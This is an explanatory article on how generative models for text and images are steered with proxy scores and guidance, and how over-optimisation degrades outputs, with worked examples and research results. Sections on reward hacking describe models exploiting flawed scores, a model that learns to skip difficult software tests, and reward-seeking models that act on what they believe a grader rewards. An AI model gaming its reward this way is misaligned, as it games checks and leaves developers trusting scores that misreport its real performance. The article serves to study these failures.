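# Controllability and reward over-optimisation in generative models for text, images and other data

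## How generative models are steered and how a good score can mislead

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new things of the same kind, such as text, pictures, video, speech, molecules or robot arm movements. After its initial training, it imitates good and bad examples alike. Its developers and users nearly always want something narrower, such as a helpful answer or a picture that fits a caption, so they steer it. Steering usually relies on a score that stands in for what people want, and it usually has a setting that controls its strength. When people steer too strongly, the score keeps improving while the outputs get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they have found it in chatbots, image generators and other kinds of model.

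### Models as probability distributions

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution p(x) over possible outputs x, and generating an output means drawing a sample from it. Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of all photographs. *Generative Predictive Control* (2025) describes the task as drawing new samples from a distribution when developers have only existing samples, the training data. A prompt changes the model's distribution, so different pictures are probable after "a red bus" than after "a sleeping cat". Formulas often omit the prompt for brevity.

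Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The program draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so developers can compute it exactly.

Diffusion and flow models, which produce many of today's generated images, videos and sounds, work on the whole output at once and remove noise from it step by step. Flow matching is the easier of the two to describe, and *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) gives a compact account. Take a training image x and an array of random noise ε of the same size, and blend them:

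x_t = (1 − t) ε + t x, with t running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean image).

Along this path the direction is constant, x − ε. A neural network is given only the blend and the value of t, and learns to predict that direction. Many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same blend, so the network's best prediction is the average of their directions. To generate an image, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted direction in small steps until t = 1. In a diffusion model, training gradually adds noise to the data and the network learns to remove it. Under some technical conditions the two approaches are equivalent.

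### Controllability, proxy scores and intended goals

Controllability is how reliably a user can make a model's output have a requested property. Prompting is the obvious way to do this, but it works less well than the polish of the outputs suggests. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. A value of some property is reachable from a given starting conversation if some input produces it. The model is controllable over a range of values if every value in the range is reachable from every starting conversation. Calibration is whether a user who asks for a value gets that value.

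Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1, and told each model after every turn how formal its last story was. After five turns, none of the three could reach the whole range of formality from at least 90% of starting points. With five worked examples in the prompt, two of them could, though they often overshot the target despite the feedback. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best image model was typically off by three or four. Larger models did better on formality, and Cheng and colleagues stress that the results hold only for the set-ups tested, but these failures occurred on easy tasks.

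Users often fail to get an image from a model even when the model can produce it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. They drew an image from a model, showed it to a person, and gave that person five attempts to make the same model reproduce it, so the target was always something the model could produce. Across ten text-to-image models, from DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion 3.5, other people rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt came closer than the first in only 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%. More than half of the improvement also appeared when the researchers rewrote the first prompt without reference to the target, so much of what looked like steering came from having extra tries.

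Most methods stronger than prompting need a measure of success that a computer can evaluate thousands or millions of times. The intended goal is what people want, such as a picture they like or a molecule that works. The proxy score is the number that a method optimises in its place. Sometimes this score comes from a rule, such as whether text-reading software can read the words on a generated shop sign. Often it comes from a reward model, a second neural network that scores each output. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs, fitting scores r so that the probability of preferring A to B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

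Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between an output's true value and its proxy score the proxy gap. The gap may be small on the outputs that the reward model saw in training, but steering moves the generative model towards different outputs, where the reward model has to extrapolate. A rising proxy score therefore needs confirmation from a held-out measure, meaning a judgement of quality that played no part in the optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements among other checks.

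### Four ways to steer

Guidance steers a diffusion or flow model during sampling. At every step, it pushes the network's prediction further towards the prompt, or towards a class such as "dog". A number called the guidance scale sets how strong the push is.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes its input. Researchers look for a direction in the space of activations that is associated with some property, such as formality or refusal, and add a multiple of it while the model runs. The size of the multiple controls how strongly the model is steered. The model's stored parameters don't change.

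Best-of-n draws n outputs from the model, computes the proxy score of each and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing even the model's activations. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points to the same winner's curse that occurs in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the top one was selected because of an error in the score.

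Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces outputs, the reward model or rule scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This cycle repeats, often for thousands of rounds. In a language model, each token counts as an action. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats each denoising step in a diffusion model as an action, with the reward given only at the end, when there is a finished picture to score.

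A widely used algorithm of this type is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project. Raw scores make a poor training signal, because a score of 0.7 may be excellent for a hard prompt and dismal for an easy one. GRPO therefore draws a group of outputs for one prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

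If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the best answer more probable and the worst less probable, and leaves the probabilities of the other two roughly unchanged. Every token of an answer, or every denoising step of a picture, receives the same advantage. A clipping rule limits the credit a single update can give for changing a probability, and a penalty discourages large departures from the starting model. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory.

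Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, it can turn a tiny difference in score into a large advantage. Four answers that score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce exactly the same advantages as four that score 0, 0, 0 and 1, with 1.73 for the best answer in both cases. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this gives extra weight to prompts whose scores vary little, and that some researchers drop the division for this reason. When the score is a proxy, a difference of 0.01 may be only error in the reward model, but GRPO trains on it as strongly as on a difference of 1.

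### The tilted distribution

The drift penalty in reinforcement learning needs a measure of drift. The usual choice is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a steered distribution p and a reference model p_ref, the generative model as it was before steering, it is

KL(p ‖ p_ref) = sum over x of p(x) log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when p puts a lot of probability on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. It is not a strict distance, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. It also does not measure how much harm steering can do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially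 while adding little KL divergence.

The standard objective is to choose p so as to maximise the average proxy score minus b times the KL divergence, where b sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Lambert goes through the algebra line by line; in short, write E_p for the average over outputs drawn from p, and combine the two terms:

E_p[ r(x) − b log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) ] = −b E_p[ log( p(x) / ( p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/b) ) ) ].

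The expression p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/b) is nearly a probability distribution. It only fails to add up to 1, so divide it by its sum over all outputs, Z, and call the result p*:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z.

With this substitution, the objective becomes b log Z − b KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. It is usually called the tilted distribution, and it is the reference distribution with each output reweighted by the exponential of its proxy score.

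He and colleagues compare two outputs and find that their relative probability under p* equals their relative probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(d/b), where d is the difference in their proxy scores. If both outputs are equally likely under the reference model, only the proxy scores determine which is more likely under p*. If the proxy ranks them in the wrong order, the worse output is therefore more likely.

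Nobody can sample exactly from p* for a real model because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, drawing a single next token correctly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. Practical methods approximate p* instead. Reinforcement learning moves towards it through many small updates. Khalaf and colleagues also propose a variant of best-of-n in which n is random. They show that, assuming uniformly distributed proxy scores, this variant comes within about 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution at the same average proxy score.

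### A worked example

Suppose a reference model has three possible outputs: an ordinary one with probability 0.90, a good one with probability 0.09 and an exploit with probability 0.01. Their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy score matches the true value for the first two outputs but is far too high for the exploit.

At b = 1 the weights are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 for the ordinary output, 0.09 × 2.718 = 0.245 for the good one and 0.01 × 7.389 = 0.074 for the exploit. They sum to Z = 1.219, and dividing each by Z gives the new probabilities. Repeating the sum with smaller values of b, which mean a weaker penalty and so harder optimisation, gives this:

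| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |
| b = 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| b = 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 | −0.70 | 3.67 |

As b decreases down the table, the mean proxy score keeps rising, but the mean true value peaks at about 0.144 near b = 0.82 and then falls. Below b = 0.53, the steered model has a lower mean true value than the unsteered model. At first, most of the probability that leaves the ordinary output goes to the good output, because the unsteered model produces it nine times as often as the exploit. But tilting multiplies the exploit's odds against the good output by exp(1/b), which is 2.7 at b = 1 and 55 at b = 0.25. Once this factor exceeds nine, the exploit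 is more common than the good output. As b approaches zero, the model comes to produce only the exploit, which is an extreme case of mode collapse, the loss of variety in which a model makes only a few kinds of output.

With best-of-n on the same three outputs, the mean true value rises to 0.52 at n = 17, turns negative at n = 69 and is −0.27 at n = 100. At n = 17 the mean proxy score is 0.99. A tilted distribution with the same mean proxy score has a mean true value of about −0.01, even though it is closer to the reference model (a KL divergence of 1.25 nats, against 1.51 for best-of-n). Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the exploit isn't selected more often when it outscores the other outputs by a wider margin. The tilted distribution has the highest mean proxy score possible for a given KL divergence, but its derivation doesn't take true value into account.

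In the example, the output with the highest score is also the worst by construction. Without such an output, the true value need not decline. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true value plus independent noise, where both follow a bell curve. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, but the expected true value still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and a family of related methods, as optimisation gets stronger, the true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so it can improve steadily or rise and then fall. Wang and colleagues call the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified score, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Whether an optimiser can find bad outputs that score highly on a given proxy is an empirical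 question.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation occurs when raising the proxy score further worsens results on the intended goal. In the example, it begins at b = 0.82. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model scores better on new examples too, but the proxy score is a flawed measure of the intended goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

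Reward hacking is getting a high proxy score in a way that the score's designers did not intend. The exploit in the example is a reward hack even in the one output in a hundred where the reference model produces it without steering. At b = 1 the steered model hacks its reward six times as often as the reference model but is still better on average. Reward hacking can therefore occur, and become more common, well before over-optimisation begins. The two are harder to distinguish when the decline in quality is spread across many outputs, as when a chatbot's answers get slightly longer and more flattering with each round of training and no single answer looks like a hack.

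Papers use the term "hacking" loosely. Khalaf and colleagues call the decline itself "inference-time reward hacking" and the point where it starts the "hacking threshold". In the definition used by He and colleagues, a proxy is hackable if some model that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference model did. The proxy in the three-output example easily meets this definition.

Neither phenomenon requires the model to know it is being scored. In best-of-n sampling, the generative model is unchanged and never receives the score; a few lines of separate code select the output that exploits it. Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* opens with the best-known case from reinforcement learning, a boat-racing game in which the boat collects points instead of finishing laps. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, remarks that the program steering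 the boat has no concept of a reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model may behave as its developers intended for as long as it expects a competent grader, while a model that has only learned to skip difficult software tests is hacking its reward without seeking it.

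## Turning up the guidance scale in an image generator

Text-to-image models routinely use guidance. Without it, their pictures often follow the prompt only loosely, and users can make them follow it more closely by raising the guidance scale. If users raise it too far, colours turn garish and the pictures for one prompt start to look alike. The proxy score is a classifier's confidence that a picture belongs to the requested class or fits the prompt. The classifier was a separate network in the first version of guidance, but is implicit in the generator's own predictions in the version now in general use.

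### Guidance from a separate classifier

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a diffusion model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by class. They separately trained a classifier to estimate the class of an image at any level of noise. An ordinary classifier is poorly suited to guiding sampling because the image is still partly noise for most of the process.

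At each step, the diffusion model predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. Classifier guidance shifts the mean before the program draws that image:

guided mean = μ + s Σ ∇ log p(c | x_t).

Here c is the requested class, x_t is the current noisy image and s is the guidance scale. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the classifier's log-probability fastest. Multiplying the gradient by s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s, so a larger s favours images for which the classifier gives class c a very high probability.

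A guidance scale of s = 1 wasn't enough to make a model trained without class labels produce the requested class, although by Bayes' rule it should have been. At that scale, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% of belonging to the right class, but they didn't look like it. At s = 10 the probability rose to nearly 100%, and a request for Welsh corgis produced recognisable corgis.

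Dhariwal and Nichol judged their images mainly by two measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of features that an image classifier called Inception computes for generated and real images; lower is better. The Inception score rises when the same classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes. For a diffusion model that already received the class label, adding guidance at s = 1 improved FID from 10.9 to 4.6, but raising s to 10 worsened it to 9.1. The Inception score rose from 101 without guidance to 187 at s = 1 and 284 at s = 10. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then 0.32.

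Both FID and the Inception score depend on a classifier, so guidance might improve the scores without improving the images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that following a classifier's gradient is also how people make adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. Guidance that fools the classifier steering it might also fool the related classifier used for evaluation. Dhariwal and Nichol had reported that they could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. Their corgi images support this, but a few good samples can't show what drives an average over 50,000 images.

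Classifiers can also guide poorly because they become confident too early. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that off-the-shelf classifiers often assign near-certain probabilities to half-finished images. Once the probability is close to 1 it can hardly rise, so its gradient vanishes and the remaining steps get almost no guidance. Javid and colleagues added a term that pulls the classifier's output towards a more even spread over the classes. Their best version reached an FID of 2.13 on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol at that size.

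### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans tested the worry about fooled classifiers by removing the classifier. During training they hid the class label from the network in a fraction of the examples, usually 10% or 20%, so that one network learned to predict noise both with the label and without it. At each sampling step, the program runs the network both ways and combines the conditional prediction ε(x_t, c) with the unconditional prediction ε(x_t):

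guided prediction = (1 + s) ε(x_t, c) − s ε(x_t) = ε(x_t, c) + s [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)].

In the second form, the bracket is the difference that the label makes to the prediction, and guidance adds a further s times this difference. Many programs display w = 1 + s instead, so a setting of 5 means s = 4. For text-to-image models, c is a prompt.

To see what this combination aims at, take the gradient of the log-density, ∇ log p(x_t), which points towards more probable noisy images. (Researchers call it the score, though it has nothing to do with a proxy score.) A well-trained network's noise prediction is approximately −σ ∇ log p(x_t), where σ is the noise level. Putting this into the formula for both predictions gives

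guided prediction ≈ −σ ∇ log [ p(x_t | c)^(1+s) / p(x_t)^s ].

By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | c) / p(x_t) equals p(c | x_t) / p(c), and p(c) is a constant. The expression in square brackets is therefore proportional to p(x_t | c) p(c | x_t)^s. This is a tilted distribution with the conditional model as its reference model, log p(c | x_t) as its proxy score and a penalty strength of b = 1/s. The probability p(c | x_t) acts as an implicit classifier, which follows from the ratio of the two densities without separate training.

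Ho and Salimans add that because real networks make prediction errors, the difference between the two predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Even so, on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, FID fell from 7.3 without guidance to 2.4 at s = 0.3. It then rose to 7.9 at s = 1 and 21.5 at s = 4, while the Inception score rose throughout, from 82 to 421. Classifier guidance had produced the same pattern, so an attack on a classifier isn't needed to explain it.

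That answer is limited because both measures still depend on the Inception network. They also don't show which scale people should use. FID penalises lost variety, which someone who wants a single good picture may never notice. *Bridging the Gap* (Patel, Salamanca and Barba, 2023) observes that practitioners often prefer high scales because the results follow the prompt more closely, and cites a text-to-video model with scales of 8 to 13.

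### A one-number example

Suppose that each picture is a single number. Across all pictures, the numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, and for the requested class they follow one with mean 1 and variance 1. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so tilting produces another bell curve, whose inverse variance is the weighted sum of the other two, with weights 1 + s and −s. At s = 4:

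1 / variance = 5 × 1 − 4 × 1/4 = 4, so the variance is 0.25;

mean = 0.25 × (5 × 1 × 1 − 4 × 1/4 × 0) = 1.25.

The class had a mean of 1, so tilting has moved the distribution away from 0, the mean of all pictures, and halved its standard deviation. As s grows without limit, the variance shrinks to zero and the mean approaches 1.33, where the implicit classifier's probability is highest.

However, real guidance doesn't produce this tilted distribution, even with perfect predictions. The sampling equations can be solved exactly for this example. At s = 4, a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise during sampling, produces samples with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.004. The mean overshoots even the value the implicit classifier scores highest, and the samples have almost no variety.

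This happens because guidance tilts distributions that already contain noise, whereas sampling from the tilted distribution would require tilting first and then adding noise. The two orders give different results. When the noise has variance 3, for example, the tilted distribution plus noise has mean 1.25 and variance 3.25. The guided prediction at that noise level corresponds to an inverse variance of 5/4 − 4/7, which gives a variance of 1.47 and a mean of 1.84. At very high noise levels, the two original curves have almost the same width, and the guided mean approaches 5. The early steps therefore pull the sample much too far, and the later steps only partly correct this.

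### Samples at the edge of the class

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guidance can give very different results from tilting. In their main case, the values of two classes fill intervals that don't overlap. The implicit classifier gives every value in the requested class a probability of 1, so tilting changes nothing, whatever the scale. But guidance with a large scale sends almost every sample to the end of the interval farthest from the other class, and the probability of an exception shrinks exponentially as the scale grows. While the noise is high, the blurred classes still overlap, so guidance pushes the sample away from the other class and past the end of its own interval. The sample comes back only as the noise disappears.

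This detour makes guidance fragile because the network has had little training outside the data, so its predictions there are less reliable. Chidambaram and colleagues show that for any nonzero average prediction error, however small, there are distributions and errors of that size for which a large enough scale leaves nearly all samples outside the data. These are constructed cases in one dimension, so they don't give the scale at which a particular image model will fail, but they offer an explanation for how even a good model can produce distorted pictures at high scales.

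Two overlapping bell curves, centred on 1 and −1, have no edge at which a guided sample would stop. As the guidance scale grows, the probability that the sample lands beyond the square root of the scale approaches 1.

Diffusion models that generate text can use guidance too. Masked discrete diffusion starts from a row of masked tokens and fills them in, and guidance changes the rates at which particular tokens appear. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the equations for outputs of one and two tokens, again assuming perfect predictions. Guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution when the output is one token, but generally not when it is two, which matches the result for images.

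The match is only partial because tokens have no intermediate values for a sample to drift through. Suppose the class "animal" contains the words dog, cat and chicken, and the class "food" contains chicken and bread. Guidance towards "animal" makes "chicken" rarer, because the two classes share it, and leaves the ratio of dogs to cats unchanged. If the classes share no tokens in any position, guidance has no effect, whereas in the interval case it pushed everything to one end.

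### The price of alignment

The gap between the tilted distribution and the real output matters because the tilted distribution is, in one precise sense, the best that any steering method could achieve. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, define two quantities for any distribution q of outputs. Write p_c for the model's unguided conditional distribution, p for its unconditional one and T for the log-ratio log(p_c / p), which equals the implicit classifier's log-probability up to a constant. Then:

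alignment gain = (average of T under q) − (average of T under p_c);

perception cost = KL(q ‖ p_c).

The gain is how much more strongly the implicit classifier ties the outputs to the prompt than it did before guidance, and the KL divergence measures how far the outputs have moved from ordinary conditional sampling. As with any proxy score, the tilted distribution has the largest possible gain for a given KL divergence. Plotting KL divergence against gain for every value of s gives a curve that Metzer and colleagues call the ideal frontier, and its slope at each point equals s. At s = 4, a small increase in gain requires an increase in KL divergence four times as large.

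The one-number example has these values on the frontier:

| Guidance scale s | Mean | Variance | Alignment gain (nats) | Perception cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.29 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Doubling the guidance scale s from 4 to 8 raises the gain by 0.04 nats and the divergence by 0.24 nats. The gain cannot exceed 0.42 nats at any scale, while the divergence has no upper limit. At s = 4, the deterministic sampler reaches a gain of 0.40 nats with a divergence of 2.40 nats. A tilted distribution with the same gain would have a divergence of only 1.30 nats, so nearly half of the sampler's divergence adds no gain.

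Metzer and colleagues found that guidance in real models also causes more KL divergence than its gain requires. They couldn't calculate the divergence of the finished images directly, so they calculated it for the whole sampling path, which needs only the two predictions that guidance already makes, and subtracted an upper bound on the part that doesn't show in the final image. For the class "zebra" in DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model, the divergence at s = 2 was at least 10.1 nats, while a tilted distribution with the same gain would have a divergence of 3.9. At s = 4 the figures were at least 43 and 11. All ten classes they examined this way had more divergence than necessary at scales up to 2. At s = 4 the estimates for coral reefs, volcanoes and football helmets were too loose to tell.

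These figures depend on both predictions being exact averages for the same underlying data at every noise level, which is only approximately true of trained networks. Chidambaram and colleagues' result on prediction errors suggests that this assumption holds least well where guidance is strongest.

A more basic limitation is that the same model generates the image and scores how well it matches the prompt. If a network has learned to associate "zebra" with some irrelevant colour or background, adding more of that colour or background counts as better alignment. Metzer and colleagues tested the implicit classifier on 300 real photographs from ten classes, and at the best noise level it chose the right class for 91% of them. This is good evidence that the classifier works on ordinary photographs, but the test doesn't cover heavily guided images, which are unlike ordinary photographs.

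The perception cost measures any departure from unguided sampling, even one that improves the image. The unguided model produces plenty of poor pictures, and moderate guidance often makes images better while having a positive perception cost. As an independent check, Metzer and colleagues compared guided and unguided images using DINOv2, a separately trained image network. In all 100 ImageNet classes tested, the measured distance between them grew with every increase in the guidance scale, which confirms that the perception cost tracks change, whether good or bad.

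The amount of distortion needed to improve alignment also depends on what the user asks for. Images of goldfish gained alignment quickly with little distortion, while images of coral reefs needed heavy distortion before they gained much, mostly by adding more coral. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, "a dog in space" was easier to strengthen than "a dog". A single default scale will therefore be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

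### Garish colours and repeated pictures

Ho and Salimans already noticed saturated colours in their images at s = 3. In the most extreme of Metzer and colleagues' pictures, which was meant to show a hook, guidance at s = 6 turned 98% of the pixels white and the hook disappeared.

In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) traced the colours to the size of the values in the model's latents. A latent is the compressed version of a picture that most current image generators denoise before a decoder turns it into pixels. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100 prompts, stronger guidance produced latents of greater overall magnitude, and larger latents decoded to more saturated images. Jin and colleagues also proved, for a mixture of bell curves, that guidance towards a class on the outside of the mixture always moves a sample further outwards than unguided sampling from the same starting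 noise. This is the many-dimensional version of the overshoot in the one-number example.

*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) traces garish colours to the low frequencies in each prediction, which carry broad areas of colour and light. Removing the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, left the garish colours in place. The problem arose in regions where the low-frequency part hardly changed from one step to the next. Small changes to the image in a constant direction add up over the steps, whereas changes that keep switching direction partly cancel out. Guidance multiplies the total until the colour reaches its limit.

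Their measurements also show that the strongest settings can improve prompt match only slightly, or even worsen it. They scored prompt match with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which played no part in the guidance. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, raising s from 4 to 14 increased colour saturation from 0.32 to 0.39, worsened FID from 37.5 to 39.9 and lowered the CLIP score from 16.75 to 16.63. In Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, the CLIP score rose from 17.1 to 17.4, but FID worsened from 91 to 113. The first model was therefore over-optimised according to both outside measures, FID and CLIP score. The second matched the prompt slightly better but lost much more in realism or variety, which FID doesn't separate.

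Lost variety is harder to notice because it only shows across several pictures. Metzer and colleagues generated sets of images with FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a recent open text-to-image model. Without guidance, the images for each prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. At s = 5.25, a recommended setting for this model, corgis in space all rode a bicycle in the same pose in front of a galaxy, and little changed except the bicycle and the light. Pictures of houses still varied in building and framing up to s = 12. For the tilted distribution, the loss of coverage (how much further the outputs have moved from the model's full range of images) equals the alignment gain plus the perception cost. Some loss of coverage is therefore inherent to guidance, and better sampling can remove only the excess.

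### Repairs to guidance

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to apply guidance only at middle noise levels and leave the first and last steps unguided. In the one-number example, if s = 4 only while the noise variance is between 0.5 and 2, a range picked by hand, the deterministic sampler ends with a mean of 1.26 and a variance of 0.20. This is close to the tilted distribution's 1.25 and 0.25, and almost exactly on the ideal frontier. Leaving the noisiest steps unguided can help because guidance at those steps aims furthest beyond the target.

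Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, replaced the hand-picked range with a computed schedule, which sets a separate scale for each step so that the finished images come as close as possible to a clean tilted distribution. The method needs only sampled images and the model's predictions, and it leaves the model unchanged. Across four image models, the computed schedules produced images that matched the prompt or class better than those from constant guidance and earlier variable schedules, at similar FID.

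Karras and colleagues, also in 2024, changed the baseline by replacing the unconditional prediction with one from a weaker version of the model. Guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two models rather than the difference that the prompt makes. The idea is that both models make similar errors, so moving further away from the weaker model's prediction moves away from those errors. Guidance therefore no longer simply pushes samples towards whatever the implicit classifier scores highly.

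Adaptive projected guidance (APG) uses the usual two predictions but splits the update computed from them into two parts. The part parallel to the model's current estimate of the clean image mostly makes the estimate's values larger, which tends to cause saturation, so APG shrinks it. The part at right angles changes the estimate's content. Metzer and colleagues compared APG's alignment gain with that of standard guidance at equal cost. On six ImageNet classes in DiT-XL/2, the change ranged from −15% for volcanoes to +19% for hourglasses, with an average of about 5%. On three prompts in the FLUX.2 models, APG's gain was about 20% to 30% larger, and the colours were visibly less intense.

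Song and Lai's own repair follows from their diagnosis. At each step, the program finds the regions where the low-frequency part has changed little since the previous step, and roughly halves their contribution to the guidance. They compared this damping with standard guidance and APG on photographs and captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The table gives FID, where lower is better:

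| Model | s | Standard guidance | APG | Low-frequency damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.7 |
| | 9 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 34.0 |
| | 14 | 39.9 | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| | 9 | 96.4 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| | 14 | 112.7 | 105.8 | 94.2 |

At s = 4, standard guidance is the best of the three on both models, and the repairs help only at high scales. For Stable Diffusion XL, the best result with damping (90.9, at s = 9) is barely better than standard guidance at s = 4, and the two have almost the same CLIP score. A user of that model could get nearly all of the benefit by lowering the scale. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gains more from damping, with an FID of 33.8 against 37.4 for the best standard setting, though its CLIP score is slightly lower. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3, damping is already better at s = 4, with 31.2 against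 37.6.

Jin and colleagues limit the size of the latent more directly. Their method rotates the estimate of the clean image away from the unconditional estimate instead of extrapolating along a straight line, and it caps the rotation at 60 degrees. They prove that the guided estimate can never be more than about 1.41 times as large as the conditional one, whereas standard guidance has no such limit.

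All these methods adjust a network that was not trained for guidance. Patel and colleagues point out that anything between two good noise predictions is probably good too, but a point far beyond them may not be. They therefore trained the network so that the extrapolated combination predicts the noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, this improved FID by about 16% on average. But the method doubles the computation for each training batch and probably makes the network worse at producing images without a label.

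## Steering a language model by changing its internal activations

Activation steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a language model's activations, which can make the model more cheerful, more formal or more likely to talk about mathematics. The size of the multiple, called the steering strength, works much like the guidance scale in a diffusion model. At high strength, the model may repeat a few words or ignore the prompt. The position of the activations along the vector is a proxy for how much of the trait the text shows, although no program computes a proxy score during steering.

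### From contrasting examples to a vector

Most current language models are transformers, networks that keep a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most activation steering changes it at one layer near the middle of the network.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built vectors for twelve traits and topics, including joy, optimism and mathematics. For joy, they collected 500 joyful passages and 500 passages that the model wrote from an empty prompt. They ran both sets through the model, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and averaged it over each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

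v = (average with the trait) − (average without it).

When the model receives a new prompt, the program replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the output away from the trait. The vector also worked when built from only ten passages of each kind.

This method assumes that a trait corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of activations. Some researchers take their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of active features from a list of many thousands.

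### What strength does to the next token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability, is a weighted sum of the activations. Adding αv therefore changes each logit by α times a fixed amount. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, this amount is

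M(z) = (average log-probability of token z after text with the concept) − (the same average after text without it).

The steered probability of z is then the original probability times exp(αM(z)), divided by the sum of this product over all tokens. This is again a tilted distribution, with M as the proxy score and a penalty strength of b = 1/α.

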